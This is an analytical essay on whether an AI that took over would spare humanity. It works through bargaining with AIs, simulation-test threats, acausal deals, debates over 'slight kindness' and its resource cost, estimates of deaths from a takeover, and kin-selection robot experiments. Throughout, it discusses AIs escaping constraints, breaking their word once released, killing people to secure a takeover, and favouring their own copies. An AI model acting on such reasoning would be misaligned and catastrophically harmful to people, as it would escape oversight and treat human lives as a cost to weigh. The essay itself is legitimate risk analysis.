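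The argument depends on that condition. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would expect to get 40% of the resources by fighting, so both would gain from a peace that gave them half. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it would expect 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, from fighting. It would accept peace only if people kept less than 2%. That might be enough for people to live on, but if the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, this share would fall to zero.

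Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would do nothing to restrain an AI this strong. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, with cheap weapons that killed people before they could respond and left everything else intact. They may be overestimating how powerful it would need to be, since an engineered virus would leave factories standing. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, an AI attacks this way while it is still far from all-powerful, and that doesn't seem impossible.

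People could try to ensure that an AI would lose a lot by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. They would also withhold any right to self-improvement, unsupervised copying or extensive privacy, since an AI could use these to become much stronger before people noticed. Such measures might well work for a while. But they protect people by keeping the AI weak enough to have something to fear, which would give it a reason to escape that position.

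### People as something to study

An AI might want to keep people around because it could learn from them. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* describes humans as a source of information, creativity and challenge that an AI that wanted to learn would be foolish to destroy. According to *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's companion pages, the AI company xAI has a similar hope and plans to make its AI care above all about truth and curiosity, on the theory that people generate truths and inspire curiosity.

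Yudkowsky and Soares test this reasoning by replacing truth with symmetry. Humans are roughly symmetrical and make a lot of car wheels, but an AI that loved symmetry could rearrange the same atoms into something far more symmetrical. Even if its odd idea of symmetry ranked humans very highly, it could get more of what it wanted by cloning the most symmetrical person and storing the copies using few resources. Similarly, wanting truths would give an AI a reason to keep people free and healthy only if people were the best available source of truths, and free and healthy people were a better source than captive ones.

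A commenter under *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* suggests a worse possibility, that a curious AI might soon learn what it could from happy people and then put others into awful situations it had not seen before. The commenter bases this on Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike.

A living society has one advantage over an archive, because it keeps producing new events, some of which the AI could not have predicted from any record. This could give an AI a reason to keep some people alive, but probably not many. Suppose the AI learns one more unit of what it wants to know with each tenfold increase in the population. Going from a thousand people to eight billion would then add about 7 units but require eight million times as much food. If the AI could run accurate simulations of people, it might not need to keep even a thousand alive.

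People might also interest an AI as part of its own history. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could preserve brains, or a digital file of how people's atoms were once arranged, instead of keeping people alive. They also doubt that an AI would care about its history.

*An appeal to AI superintelligence*, which is addressed to a future AI, makes a more cautious version of the argument, that the AI should spare people because it might discover a use for them later. This has some force, because an agent that kills everyone can't easily undo it. One reply grants that some of the appeal's arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans, but says they don't require keeping anywhere near the present number. Frozen embryos, or genomes that the AI knew how to grow into people, would keep most of its options open with very few resources.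 A commenter also doubts that the appeal's arguments would lead an AI to give people lives worth living.

### Who may be watching

Alexey Turchin also writes to future AIs in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021). He assumes that an AI interested in improving itself will read whatever people have written about AI, so he offers it around forty arguments for sparing humanity. He writes mainly for what he calls a Young AI, one that has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He guesses that publishing the text improves humanity's chances of survival by about 1%. A 2017 version was an entry for an AI alignment prize.

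Several of his arguments rely on the AI being unsure whether it is in a simulation that someone has built to see how it treats people. If it kills them, the testers may switch it off, and it will achieve nothing further. This gives the AI a reason to spare people even if they do no work for it, and the reason counts towards S because sparing them protects the AI's other goals.

Killing people would gain a very powerful AI so little that a slight suspicion might be enough. Let p be the probability that it is in a test of this kind, and let g be the fraction by which killing people would increase what it achieves if it isn't. Sparing people scores 1, and killing them scores (1 − p)(1 + g) on average. The AI should spare them if

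p > g / (1 + g),

and when g is very small the right-hand side is almost equal to g. At the upper end of Christiano's guess, g is a billionth, so a probability of just over one in a billion would be enough. Turchin puts the value of people's atoms to the AI lower still, at less than one part in a hundred billion.

Beyond survival, he wants the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on treating people well. An AI that controlled a galaxy would then give people the energy of 100,000 stars. Even a millionth of the Sun's output is about two thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth. By the same calculation, the AI would need to believe there was about a one-in-a-million chance of a test that demanded this much.

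Someone could try to make such tests more likely. According to Turchin, Rolf Nelson promised in 2007 that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI then couldn't tell whether it was one of the simulations. Turchin notes that the hostile AI might doubt that anyone would build a friendly AI, that Nelson would have access to it, or that it could simulate a hostile AI well enough.

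The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify belief in God, and some of the same objections apply. An AI might ignore very small probabilities. Turchin replies that the probability of being in a simulation isn't small and may well be above one half. But p is the probability of being in a particular kind of simulation, whose makers switch off AIs that kill people, and that could be much lower.

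Other testers might switch off an AI that wasted resources on people, and if they are as likely as the first kind, the two considerations cancel out. Turchin answers that killing people is irreversible, while an AI that spares them can still kill them later. This gives an uncertain AI a good reason to wait, but only as long as that reason outweighs what the AI loses by waiting. An AI that kept good records would also lose less by killing people. Turchin seems to foresee this, since one of his sections is titled "Kill us in reversible way".

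If the AI wants paperclips only in the real world, switching off a simulated copy would not reduce the number of real paperclips. The threat would therefore give it no reason to behave well unless the testers also offered to make real paperclips in return. Because there are so many possible testers and terms, the AI would have to compare tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

### Bargains without contact

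Some people hope that an AI could make a deal with agents it will never meet. This might be possible because some decision theories let an agent take account of how others respond to their predictions of what it will do. In the usual example, a player can take two boxes or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, a player following such a theory takes only the second box, because players who do this win more on average.

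An AI might reason similarly about humanity. Suppose people have locked it in a computer and will release it only if they predict that it will give them half the universe in return. It might seem that the AI should keep its side of the bargain, since agents that keep such bargains get released.

This works only if people's prediction depends on what the AI will really do. If the predictor fills the box whatever the player will choose, the player should take both boxes. Likewise, suppose people look at an AI they only partly understand, guess there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, and decide that an expected quarter of the universe is good enough. They would have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI can double its paperclips by breaking its word.

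To make the bargain work, people would have to tell an honest AI from one that had learned to look honest. They would have to say exactly what they wanted done with their half, in terms the AI would understand the same way. They would also have to keep it from manipulating them or escaping while they checked. Anyone who could do all this would probably know enough about AI minds to build one that was on their side from the start. Distant bargains are possible in principle, but they don't offer much to a civilisation that doesn't understand the AI it has made.

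Aliens might be better able than humans to bargain with an AI. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that keeps records of the people it has killed, then meets aliens who have a superintelligence and sells them a copy. The aliens might use the records to run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI, though they don't consider it a happy one. The prospect of a sale would give the AI a reason to make good records of people, but not to keep them alive.

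### What happens as the AI grows more capable

An AI no longer needs human labour once machines can do the work reliably. People can keep a comparative advantage for longer, but a stronger AI can also take their resources more easily, so it may lose its reason to trade with them while they still have something to sell. The AI may always have some interest in studying people, but its reason to keep them alive for this weakens as better records and simulations take their place.

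The suspicion of being watched, by contrast, need not fade as a reason when an AI grows more powerful. It could even grow stronger, because an AI with more resources has more to lose if it fails a test. Even a more intelligent AI might be unable to tell whether it was in a simulation, since a good enough one could contain no evidence of it. But this reason favours people only if the AI thinks the most likely watchers want them alive, and we have no way of knowing whether it would think that.

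An AI with these reasons to keep people alive would still look for a way to get the same benefits with fewer resources, unless it also valued people's survival at least slightly for its own sake.

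## An AI that cares about people very slightly

Suppose V is slightly above zero. The AI still wants paperclips far more than anything else, but it would give up a few to keep people alive, and a few might be enough. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain a powerful AI at most a billionth more resources. He argued that with so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI killed everyone.

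Christiano and Soares discussed this in the comments on another of Soares's posts, which argued that broad concern for other beings is a feature of human values that an AI would not develop automatically. Christiano agreed that nobody should count on an AI developing it. But he thought Soares and Yudkowsky both gave the impression that an AI would care so little about people that it would rather use them for their atoms, and he objected to that.

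### A millionth for the cows

Christiano thinks people care a little about what cows want, and would not be satisfied with a cow-shaped object that looked nicer in a field. People kill cows because they gain something substantial from it, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents happened to exist, though cows would get only a small part of that. He calls this concern for weak agents' preferences "kindness" and measures it by the share of its resources an agent would devote to them.

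For humanity, a trillionth comes to about $100 a year. Christiano says most societies would spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth. Humans, the one intelligent species we can observe, have more than a millionth, so he asks why an AI would have a million times less.

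Cows are an awkward example because, as one critic of the argument points out, people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. People care slightly about cows but kill them because they value meat more. An AI that cared slightly about us would be less dangerous to us than we are to cattle only if it had much less to gain from killing us than we gain from beef.

Christiano also thinks a little kindness could arise by chance in a mind with many separate preferences. Suppose an AI has a thousand preferences, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being a concern for weaker beings. If the preferences arise independently, the probability that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they are so closely linked that either all of them are kind or none are, the probability is still one in a thousand. An AI's preferences would all come from the same training, so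 they would probably be somewhat correlated, but nobody knows how much.

### Granting wishes to a baby

Soares accepts that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy people's preferences in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of enjoying the result, but he doubts that the AI would do it in that way. He renames the trait "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many connotations, and he argues that most ways of defining it would turn out badly.

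An AI might grant everyone's wishes, for example, and leave only the most careful people alive and well. It might act on what people say they want, on what their behaviour suggests they want, or on what they would want after thinking about it for a very long time, and these could lead to quite different futures. Soares asks whether an AI that satisfied a baby's present preferences would let the baby grow up.

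Soares also doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could set the fish on a path towards becoming wiser creatures that understood friendship. He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship rather than give it what it asked for. So a stronger creature may use even the little it sets aside for a weaker one on something that is close to what the weaker one wants, but that the stronger one likes better. An AI that cared slightly about people might use its trillionth of resources on altered people, or on something that was no longer a person.

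Christiano replies that when ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they try something else. He imagines a weaker species that can talk, waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave the species a trillionth of the universe, since humans gain nothing from murdering them and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice. Another expects the humans to remake the species' society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first guesses better, because in practice people who want to respect someone's preferences usually consult them and give some weight to their autonomy. He considers it misleading to say that only a rare and exact form of caring would stop a helper from killing the creatures it meant to help.

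Soares worries that an AI's help could come as a series of changes, each of which people accept, and end somewhere they would have rejected if they had seen it at the beginning. He is less worried about help that people would hate from the start. Many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, he says, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. Another participant answered that someone afraid of harming aliens in this way could leave them alone. That seems right, but it assumes that the helper worries about doing harm, and Soares's point is that a helper who cares only slightly might not.

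He said the exchange had moved him a little towards thinking that a badly aligned AI would keep people alive but warp them, instead of killing them, and that Christiano's argument plausibly supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this. The desire to stay alive is among the simplest and most common human preferences, so an AI that gave any weight to what people want would probably notice it. Christiano's argument therefore gives more reason to expect that people would survive than that they would live well.

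### What a trillionth would buy

Whether a slight concern is enough depends on its price. Let e be the weight that an agent gives to human survival, and let R be the share of its resources that it spends on its own goal. H is 1 if people live and 0 if they die. The agent's utility is

(1 − e)R + eH.

If people die, the agent spends everything on its own goal and scores 1 − e. If keeping them alive takes a share c of its resources, it scores (1 − e)(1 − c) + e. The second score is higher when e > (1 − e)c, which is to say when

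e / (1 − e) > c.

Here V is e, K is (1 − e)c, and S is zero. When e is very small, K is almost equal to c, so the agent keeps people alive if e, its weight on their survival, is greater than c, the share of its resources that their survival requires.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a gap in a Dyson sphere that would let sunlight reach Earth and would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. An agent that gives people a weight of one trillionth (10⁻¹²) would not leave the gap, because that weight is about 450 times smaller than the share of output it would lose.

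But an AI that could enclose the Sun could probably reach other stars too. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2025 notes on deaths from AI takeover, says in the discussion below them that giving people an entire star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources such an AI could eventually use. The gap would then take less than 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ of those resources, and a weight of a trillionth would be more than enough.

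Greenblatt thinks energy would be a minor part of what the AI would give up in any case, and that its main loss would come from delay. Before its factories made the Earth unlivable, it would have to build shelters and move people into them, which he thinks would probably take less than a month. The delay would put a few more galaxies out of its reach, a loss he estimates at well under a billionth of everything the AI could ever have.

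Suppose a year's delay would lose the agent a billionth of the value it could otherwise get. If it gave humanity's survival a weight of a trillionth, it would accept a delay of up to a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours, to preserve humanity.

| What the agent gives up | Share of its resources | Is a weight of one trillionth enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A gap for sunlight, if it will only ever have the Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No |
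| The same gap, if it will have all reachable stars | Under 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ | Yes |
| A month's delay, if a year loses it a billionth | About 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | No |
| Nine hours' delay, on the same assumption | About 10⁻¹² | Just about |

Christiano says that if AI progresses the way he thinks Soares and Yudkowsky expect, which he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days instead of months. So the faster they expect an AI to advance, the less it would need to care about people.

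An agent that rejected one way of keeping people alive would look for another that used fewer resources. It could house people in shelters and let the Earth outside freeze. Shelters that used a hundred times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on would take about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. An agent with a weight of a trillionth would accept that even if it never left the solar system, provided that building the shelters didn't delay it. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people only as digital copies, which many people would regard as dying, might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources or less, mostly because of the delay while it scanned them.

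### Setting aside a budget

This agent differs from one that reserves a fixed one trillionth of its resources for people and uses that whole share on them, regardless of what else it could be used for.

If this second agent had only the Sun, its budget would be about 380 terawatts. That is about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth receives now, but nearly 500 times the power human bodies use, and the agent would devote the surplus to people too. In the first agent's utility function, H is 1 whether people live in comfort or in a warehouse, so it would use only the resources needed to keep them alive. If every method took at least a trillionth of its resources, it would use none, while the second agent would still use its trillionth and might save some people.

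Because R is a share, the formula also implicitly assumes that an agent willing to give up a trillionth of a small fortune would give up a trillionth of a vast one. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. A commenter on the notes from Redwood Research denies that slight caring has to work this way. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents eats only peaches, rather than making 1% of their fruit apples.

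Suppose an agent scores 1 for every star it uses and 1,000 for human survival. If it thinks it will only have one star, it would give up that star to save people. It then discovers that it can reach 10²⁰ stars, and that waiting while people move into shelters would lose it a billionth of them. It doesn't wait, because those 100 billion stars are worth more to it than the 1,000 points for human survival. Its values haven't changed, but e, calculated as a share, has fallen from about 0.999 to 10⁻¹⁷.

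Greenblatt answers that this is a slight preference. He defines caring slightly as being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. People seem to care this way. He says that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. He thinks this kind of caring could come naturally to an AI too, though it isn't guaranteed. One critic calls it "absolutely bonkers" to expect this of a superintelligence, since a mind that ignored large differences in quantity would be bad at many other things. Greenblatt doesn't think it's obvious that advanced minds must value resources in proportion to their amount. Neither has an example to point to, and whether advanced minds must value resources this way could matter more than the size of e.

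### How people could die anyway

An AI might kill people to help it take over. Suppose that killing everyone would raise its chance of success from 90% to 91%. Sparing them would mean giving up a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain, and a weight of a billionth on their survival would be ten million times too small to make up for that. Christiano thinks weak AIs are especially likely to be in this position, and that they might also carry out threats to make people back down. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and an AI may need human allies for a time. Greenblatt points out that in the story AI 2027, killing most people at the end hardly improves the AI's prospects.

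Several AIs could each care about people and still kill them by competing with each other. Suppose two AIs are racing to settle space, each gives human survival a weight of one millionth, and either would lose a tenth of its eventual share by slowing down alone. If the other AI is racing, its factories will boil the oceans anyway, so slowing down saves nobody. If the other has slowed down, racing gains a tenth and loses something worth only a millionth. Either way, racing is the better choice for each AI, so both race. An agreement that both could trust would take less than a billionth from each, and Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs could reach one in time. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He says that going a few days faster hardly changes the total that all the AIs get, but can greatly change how much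 one of them gets.

Other preferences could outweigh the concern even in an AI with no rivals. It might be so impatient that it considered a month's delay worse than losing a millionth of the future, by a wide margin. It might want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre. It might have many other minor concerns that it ranked above people. Greenblatt also thinks it plausible, but unlikely, that an AI would simply never act on its concern, since human organisations rarely do a good job of tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work.

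Finally, the AI could strongly want something involving people that conflicts with their survival. Much of an AI's training involves people, so it might well come to want something that involves them too. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI that wants a particular pattern of activity found in human brains, and fills the world with chips that imitate it. Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of spite. Christiano agrees that an AI could want things for people that they would hate, but he thinks spite is less likely in AIs than in humans because AIs would gain nothing from it in training. The participant suggested that training AIs against one another might change that.

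### Guesses with numbers

Christiano thinks that an AI takeover, if it happened, would have a roughly 50% chance of killing billions of people. His estimate covers war, failed coordination and hostile preferences as well as indifference, which he thinks accounts for less than half of the danger. He objects to arguments that death is nearly certain, but says that losing control of the future would be a grave and irreversible mistake even if everyone lived. Soares said in their exchange that he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on his own view that an AI's way of caring would leave people dead.

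Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research also assume a takeover. He estimates that it would kill half of humanity in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent, or copies them into a computer when they wouldn't accept this on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover leaves everyone dead in this sense within 300 years.

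He builds the estimate from smaller ones. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. The chance that they have one and it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. After adjusting this, partly because he sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motivation, above one part in a thousand, he puts the chance that industrial expansion causes extinction at 15%. He adds about 4% for an active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. He also gives the takeover itself a 5% chance of killing everyone if industrial expansion wouldn't. The total is roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

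Much of the 85% comes from the chance that distant agents who care about people would reward the AI for sparing them. When asked, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his hope rested on this kind of trade and 40% on the AI's own concern. In a later comment, he gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. If we leave out trade and keep his one-in-five chance that a small motivation fails, we get 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%, instead of his earlier figure of about 70%. Readers who doubt the argument from trade should therefore be much more pessimistic than his headline figures. By the time of that comment, he had also become a bit less optimistic, and gave perhaps a 35% chance that rapid industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity.

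In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin puts more weight on the extremes, where either few people die or nearly everyone does. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction of people survive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures don't assume a takeover. If there is one, he estimates that the expected share of deaths is about 89%. He seems to count the first two outcomes as takeovers and assume that the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89%.

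Levin argues that people would fight an AI that was boiling the oceans, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that hospitals, armies and power grids hold losses down until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this to air accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board.

The argument about resistance works well against a story in which an AI with a slight concern for people calmly lets billions die as a by-product of its factories. The comparison with aircraft is weaker, because there are records of thousands of crashes but none of an AI takeover. An AI might use a plague, and plagues have sometimes killed a third or half of a population and then stopped. All these figures are judgements by people who have thought about the subject, not measurements, and Greenblatt describes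 his own notes as low-effort and very speculative.

### Where the concern would come from, and for whom

The numbers reflect a disagreement about how minds come to care about weaker ones. In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents that made humans kind. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship, and predicted what others would do by empathising with them. On this view, an alien species might have a 5% chance of being kind, and an AI produced by present methods would have almost no chance.

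Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten different things each made humans somewhat kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and another kind of mind would probably have its own reasons to be kind. Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are known to be kind, and reward the AIs for at least appearing kind. He could accept odds of 50% or somewhat lower that an AI would be kind, but says that odds near zero seem "like a joke".

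Christiano takes one counterargument seriously. Evolution shaped human motives before our ancestors could reason about what served their genes, and it might have removed our kindness if it had kept shaping us as we became more intelligent. AI training does continue as the system becomes more intelligent. Christiano replies that this would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, though he agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious disadvantage would eventually lose it. One reader found the rest of his case persuasive about aliens, but because of this counterargument still thought AIs were unlikely to be kind.

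Even if an AI's concern for people survived training, it might not keep applying to the people who now exist. Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the discussion, expects ideas like "existing", "weak" and "preference" to lose their clear meaning as a mind learns more and thinks harder. He suspects that after enough reflection, he himself would give no special consideration to beings just because they were alive in 2022. He compares this to how modern people stopped caring about sky gods without feeling that they had given up one of their values. Greenblatt replies that if this were true of people in general, humanity would on reflection choose to end itself and use the resources for something else, which he finds implausible. He thinks most people would want to spare anyone who didn't want to die.

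He may well be right about people, who would be deciding about themselves and their families, but an AI would be deciding about somebody else. If it cared slightly that the eight billion people now alive should get what they want, a ten-billionth of its resources might save them all. But if it instead cared slightly that broadly human minds should exist, it could make some new ones later, to a design it preferred, and would have no reason to delay its factories even briefly to save us.

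## Simulated robots that evolved to help their relatives

Natural selection gave many animals a tendency to help their relatives. If the same process can work on machines, an AI might come to help others without any developer intending it. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, bred simulated robots that at first behaved at random. After 500 generations, robots in some populations gave away most of the food they collected, while robots in others kept nearly all of it. The difference depended on how closely related the robots in a group were and how much they lost by sharing.

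### How a tendency to help can spread

A honeybee worker gathers food for her mother's larvae and has no offspring of her own. Biologists call such behaviour altruistic because it benefits others while reducing the number of offspring the helper can expect (*Biological Altruism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). The word implies nothing about the animal's morals or intentions (Rubin, *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*). It seems natural selection should remove altruism, since animals that give up offspring leave fewer descendants to inherit the tendency.

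A gene for helping can still spread if the help goes often enough to others that carry it. Suppose one animal in ten carries such a gene, and each animal has one partner. Each carrier gives up 1 offspring so that its partner can have 3 more, while non-carriers give nothing. If partners are strangers, every animal has a 10% chance of being paired with a carrier. If they are full siblings, the chance is 55% for a carrier and 5% for a non-carrier, because siblings have a 50% chance of inheriting the same copy of the gene and, when they don't, are no more likely to match than strangers are.

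| Partner | Change in a carrier's offspring | Change in a non-carrier's offspring | Carrier's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | −1 |
| Full sibling | 0.55 × 3 − 1 = 0.65 | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | 0.5 |

Among strangers, carriers and non-carriers receive the same help on average, but only carriers give something up to help others, so the gene dies out. The gene spreads among siblings because carriers receive enough extra help to more than make up for what they give up.

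The biologist Bill Hamilton published a general rule for such cases in 1964. If the helper loses c offspring and the one it helps gains b, a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c.

Here r is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the other individual is to carry the same gene than a random member of the population. It is 0 if the individual is no more likely to carry the gene and 1 if it is certain to carry it. In the example, a random animal has a 10% chance of carrying the gene, a carrier's sibling has a 55% chance, and an exact copy of the carrier has a 100% chance. Since 55% is halfway between 10% and 100%, the sibling's relatedness is 0.5. For siblings, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1. For strangers, rb is zero however large b is, so a gene that makes animals give up anything for strangers will decline.

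Hamilton credited the extra offspring to the helper that caused them instead of the animal that has them. An individual's inclusive fitness, in this sense, is its effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) calculates it for a single act by multiplying the recipient's gain by r and subtracting the helper's loss. The helper in the example gains 1.5 through its sibling and loses 1 itself, for a net gain of 0.5, as in the table. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. In either case his gain would exactly equal his loss, because brothers have a relatedness of one half and cousins one eighth.

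Relatedness measures how genetically similar individuals are compared with the population average, so a gene that everybody has doesn't make strangers related. The DNA that all humans share therefore doesn't give anyone an inherited motive to save the species.

### Eight robots and eight pieces of food

Waibel and colleagues simulated Alice, a real wheeled robot measuring 2 by 2 by 4 centimetres. They put eight robots and eight food items in a square arena 50 centimetres across, with one white wall and three black ones. Robots collected food by pushing it into a strip along the white wall. Each robot had four infrared sensors for detecting nearby objects and telling food from other robots, and two vision sensors for finding the white wall.

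The six sensors fed a small neural network with three outputs. Two set the speeds of the robot's wheels, and the third determined whether the robot shared the reward for any food it delivered. For each food item, a robot that kept the reward got c points. If it shared, it got nothing and its seven group-mates split b points equally. Each robot had 33 genes, one for each connection in the network, and each gene was a number from 0 to 255 that set the connection's strength. The team didn't include a special gene for altruism.

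Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups. Every group foraged ten times for 60 seconds each, and the program then picked genomes for the next generation. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its points, including those it had received from group-mates. The program occasionally combined two genomes, and each gene had about a 4% chance of being changed at random. The program repeated this for 500 generations.

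The team controlled relatedness by cloning robots. A group of eight robots picked at random had a relatedness of 0, and a group of eight clones had a relatedness of 1. A group with seven copies of one robot and one outsider had a relatedness of about 0.75, because each copy had six clones among its seven group-mates and the outsider had none. Other mixtures gave values of roughly 0.5 and 0.25.

Waibel and colleagues combined these five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, and ran 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations. They used simulations because evolving real robots for hundreds of generations would have been impossible, but their earlier work had shown that genomes evolved in simulation produced similar behaviour in real robots.

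### When the robots began to share

Hamilton's rule can be rewritten as r > c/b, so it predicts that robots will evolve to share food when their relatedness is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. In every case, the switch from keeping food to sharing it came where the rule predicted. When c/b was only 0.01, robots shared most of their food at all four levels of relatedness above zero, but almost none when they were unrelated.

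When r equalled c/b, a robot's inclusive fitness was the same whether it shared or not, so the rule predicts that only chance will change the amount of sharing. On average, robots in these populations still shared about half their food, as they had in the first generation, but the amount varied widely between populations. The standardised variance was 0.204, compared with 0.018 when r was greater than c/b and 0.015 when it was smaller. Even far from the threshold, sharing never quite reached 0 or 100%, because mutations kept producing a few exceptions.

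The team's points system fixed the cost and benefit of sharing in advance, and neither depended on what the other robots did. In those conditions, Hamilton's rule is not much more than the arithmetic in the table above. But biologists often derive the rule by assuming that genes have small effects and don't interact, and it predicted which populations would share even though neither was true of these robots. A single mutation changed the amount of food a robot collected by more than 25% in over 40% of tests, and in nearly 60% the effect of a mutation depended on a second gene.

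The rule is harder to test in animals, because the benefit of one animal's help often depends on what others do. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) note in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* that there have been relatively few tests, and hardly any in vertebrates that raise their young cooperatively. In their own study, birds that cared for others' young became less likely to survive. Birch explains in *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas* that people have argued for fifty years about whether such a simple calculation can be right. The robots are good evidence that selection can produce altruism this way, but they can't show how much of the altruism in nature arose like that.

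### Helping without recognising relatives

Waibel's robots couldn't recognise their relatives, because they all looked the same, began each trial in random positions and had no memory of past encounters. When a robot shared, all seven group-mates benefited, including any unrelated to it. Most of the help went to relatives only because the researchers had grouped relatives together.

Pairs of simulated robots behaved similarly in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*. Robots that always worked with a clone of themselves evolved to help often, while those with random partners hardly helped at all. The second group helped less often than they would have by accident if they couldn't see their partners, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

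In these experiments, a program scored the robots and selected the parents of the next generation. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) used no score in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. They put up to 2,500 simulated agents in a grid where plants grew. An agent died if it ran out of energy, and it could reproduce if it had enough. It could also feed a neighbour by giving up as much energy as one plant provided. Offspring inherited their parent's neural network with small random changes, so their relatedness to the parent was close to 1.

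The agents evolved to feed their own young. They did so more often, and favoured their own offspring more strongly, in simulations where being fed did more to lengthen an infant's life. This benefit explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the agents fed one another (on a logarithmic scale).

The team then placed newborns at random instead of next to their parents, which greatly weakened the link between the benefit and the amount of feeding. Preventing agents from seeing which infants were their own weakened the link less. Parents could still do fairly well by feeding any nearby infant, because their own young were usually close by.

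An agent with a habit of helping whoever is close by might also feed an unrelated neighbour, so people might benefit from living among AIs with this habit. But an AI could easily tell a person from a copy of itself, and if selection continued to act on AIs, lineages that helped only their own copies would tend to do better.

### Copies and people

Suppose an AI had inherited motives of this kind and valued others in proportion to their relatedness to it. An exact copy would have a relatedness of 1, so the AI would give up its own existence to save two copies. People would have a relatedness of 0, because saving a person's life does nothing to spread the AI's weights (the numbers that determine how its neural network behaves). The AI would therefore place no value on saving people, even eight billion of them.

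V would therefore still be zero for such an AI, even though it could make great sacrifices for its copies. K could also be higher than for an AI indifferent to its copies, because the land and electricity that people use could be used to run more copies. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another over people. It points out that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. A later section looks at whether language models already favour text written by AI.

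Copies have a relatedness of 1 only if the population also includes other kinds of AI. If every AI ran the same weights, helping a copy couldn't give those weights an advantage over any others. Loyalty to copies would therefore evolve in this way only where different lineages competed.

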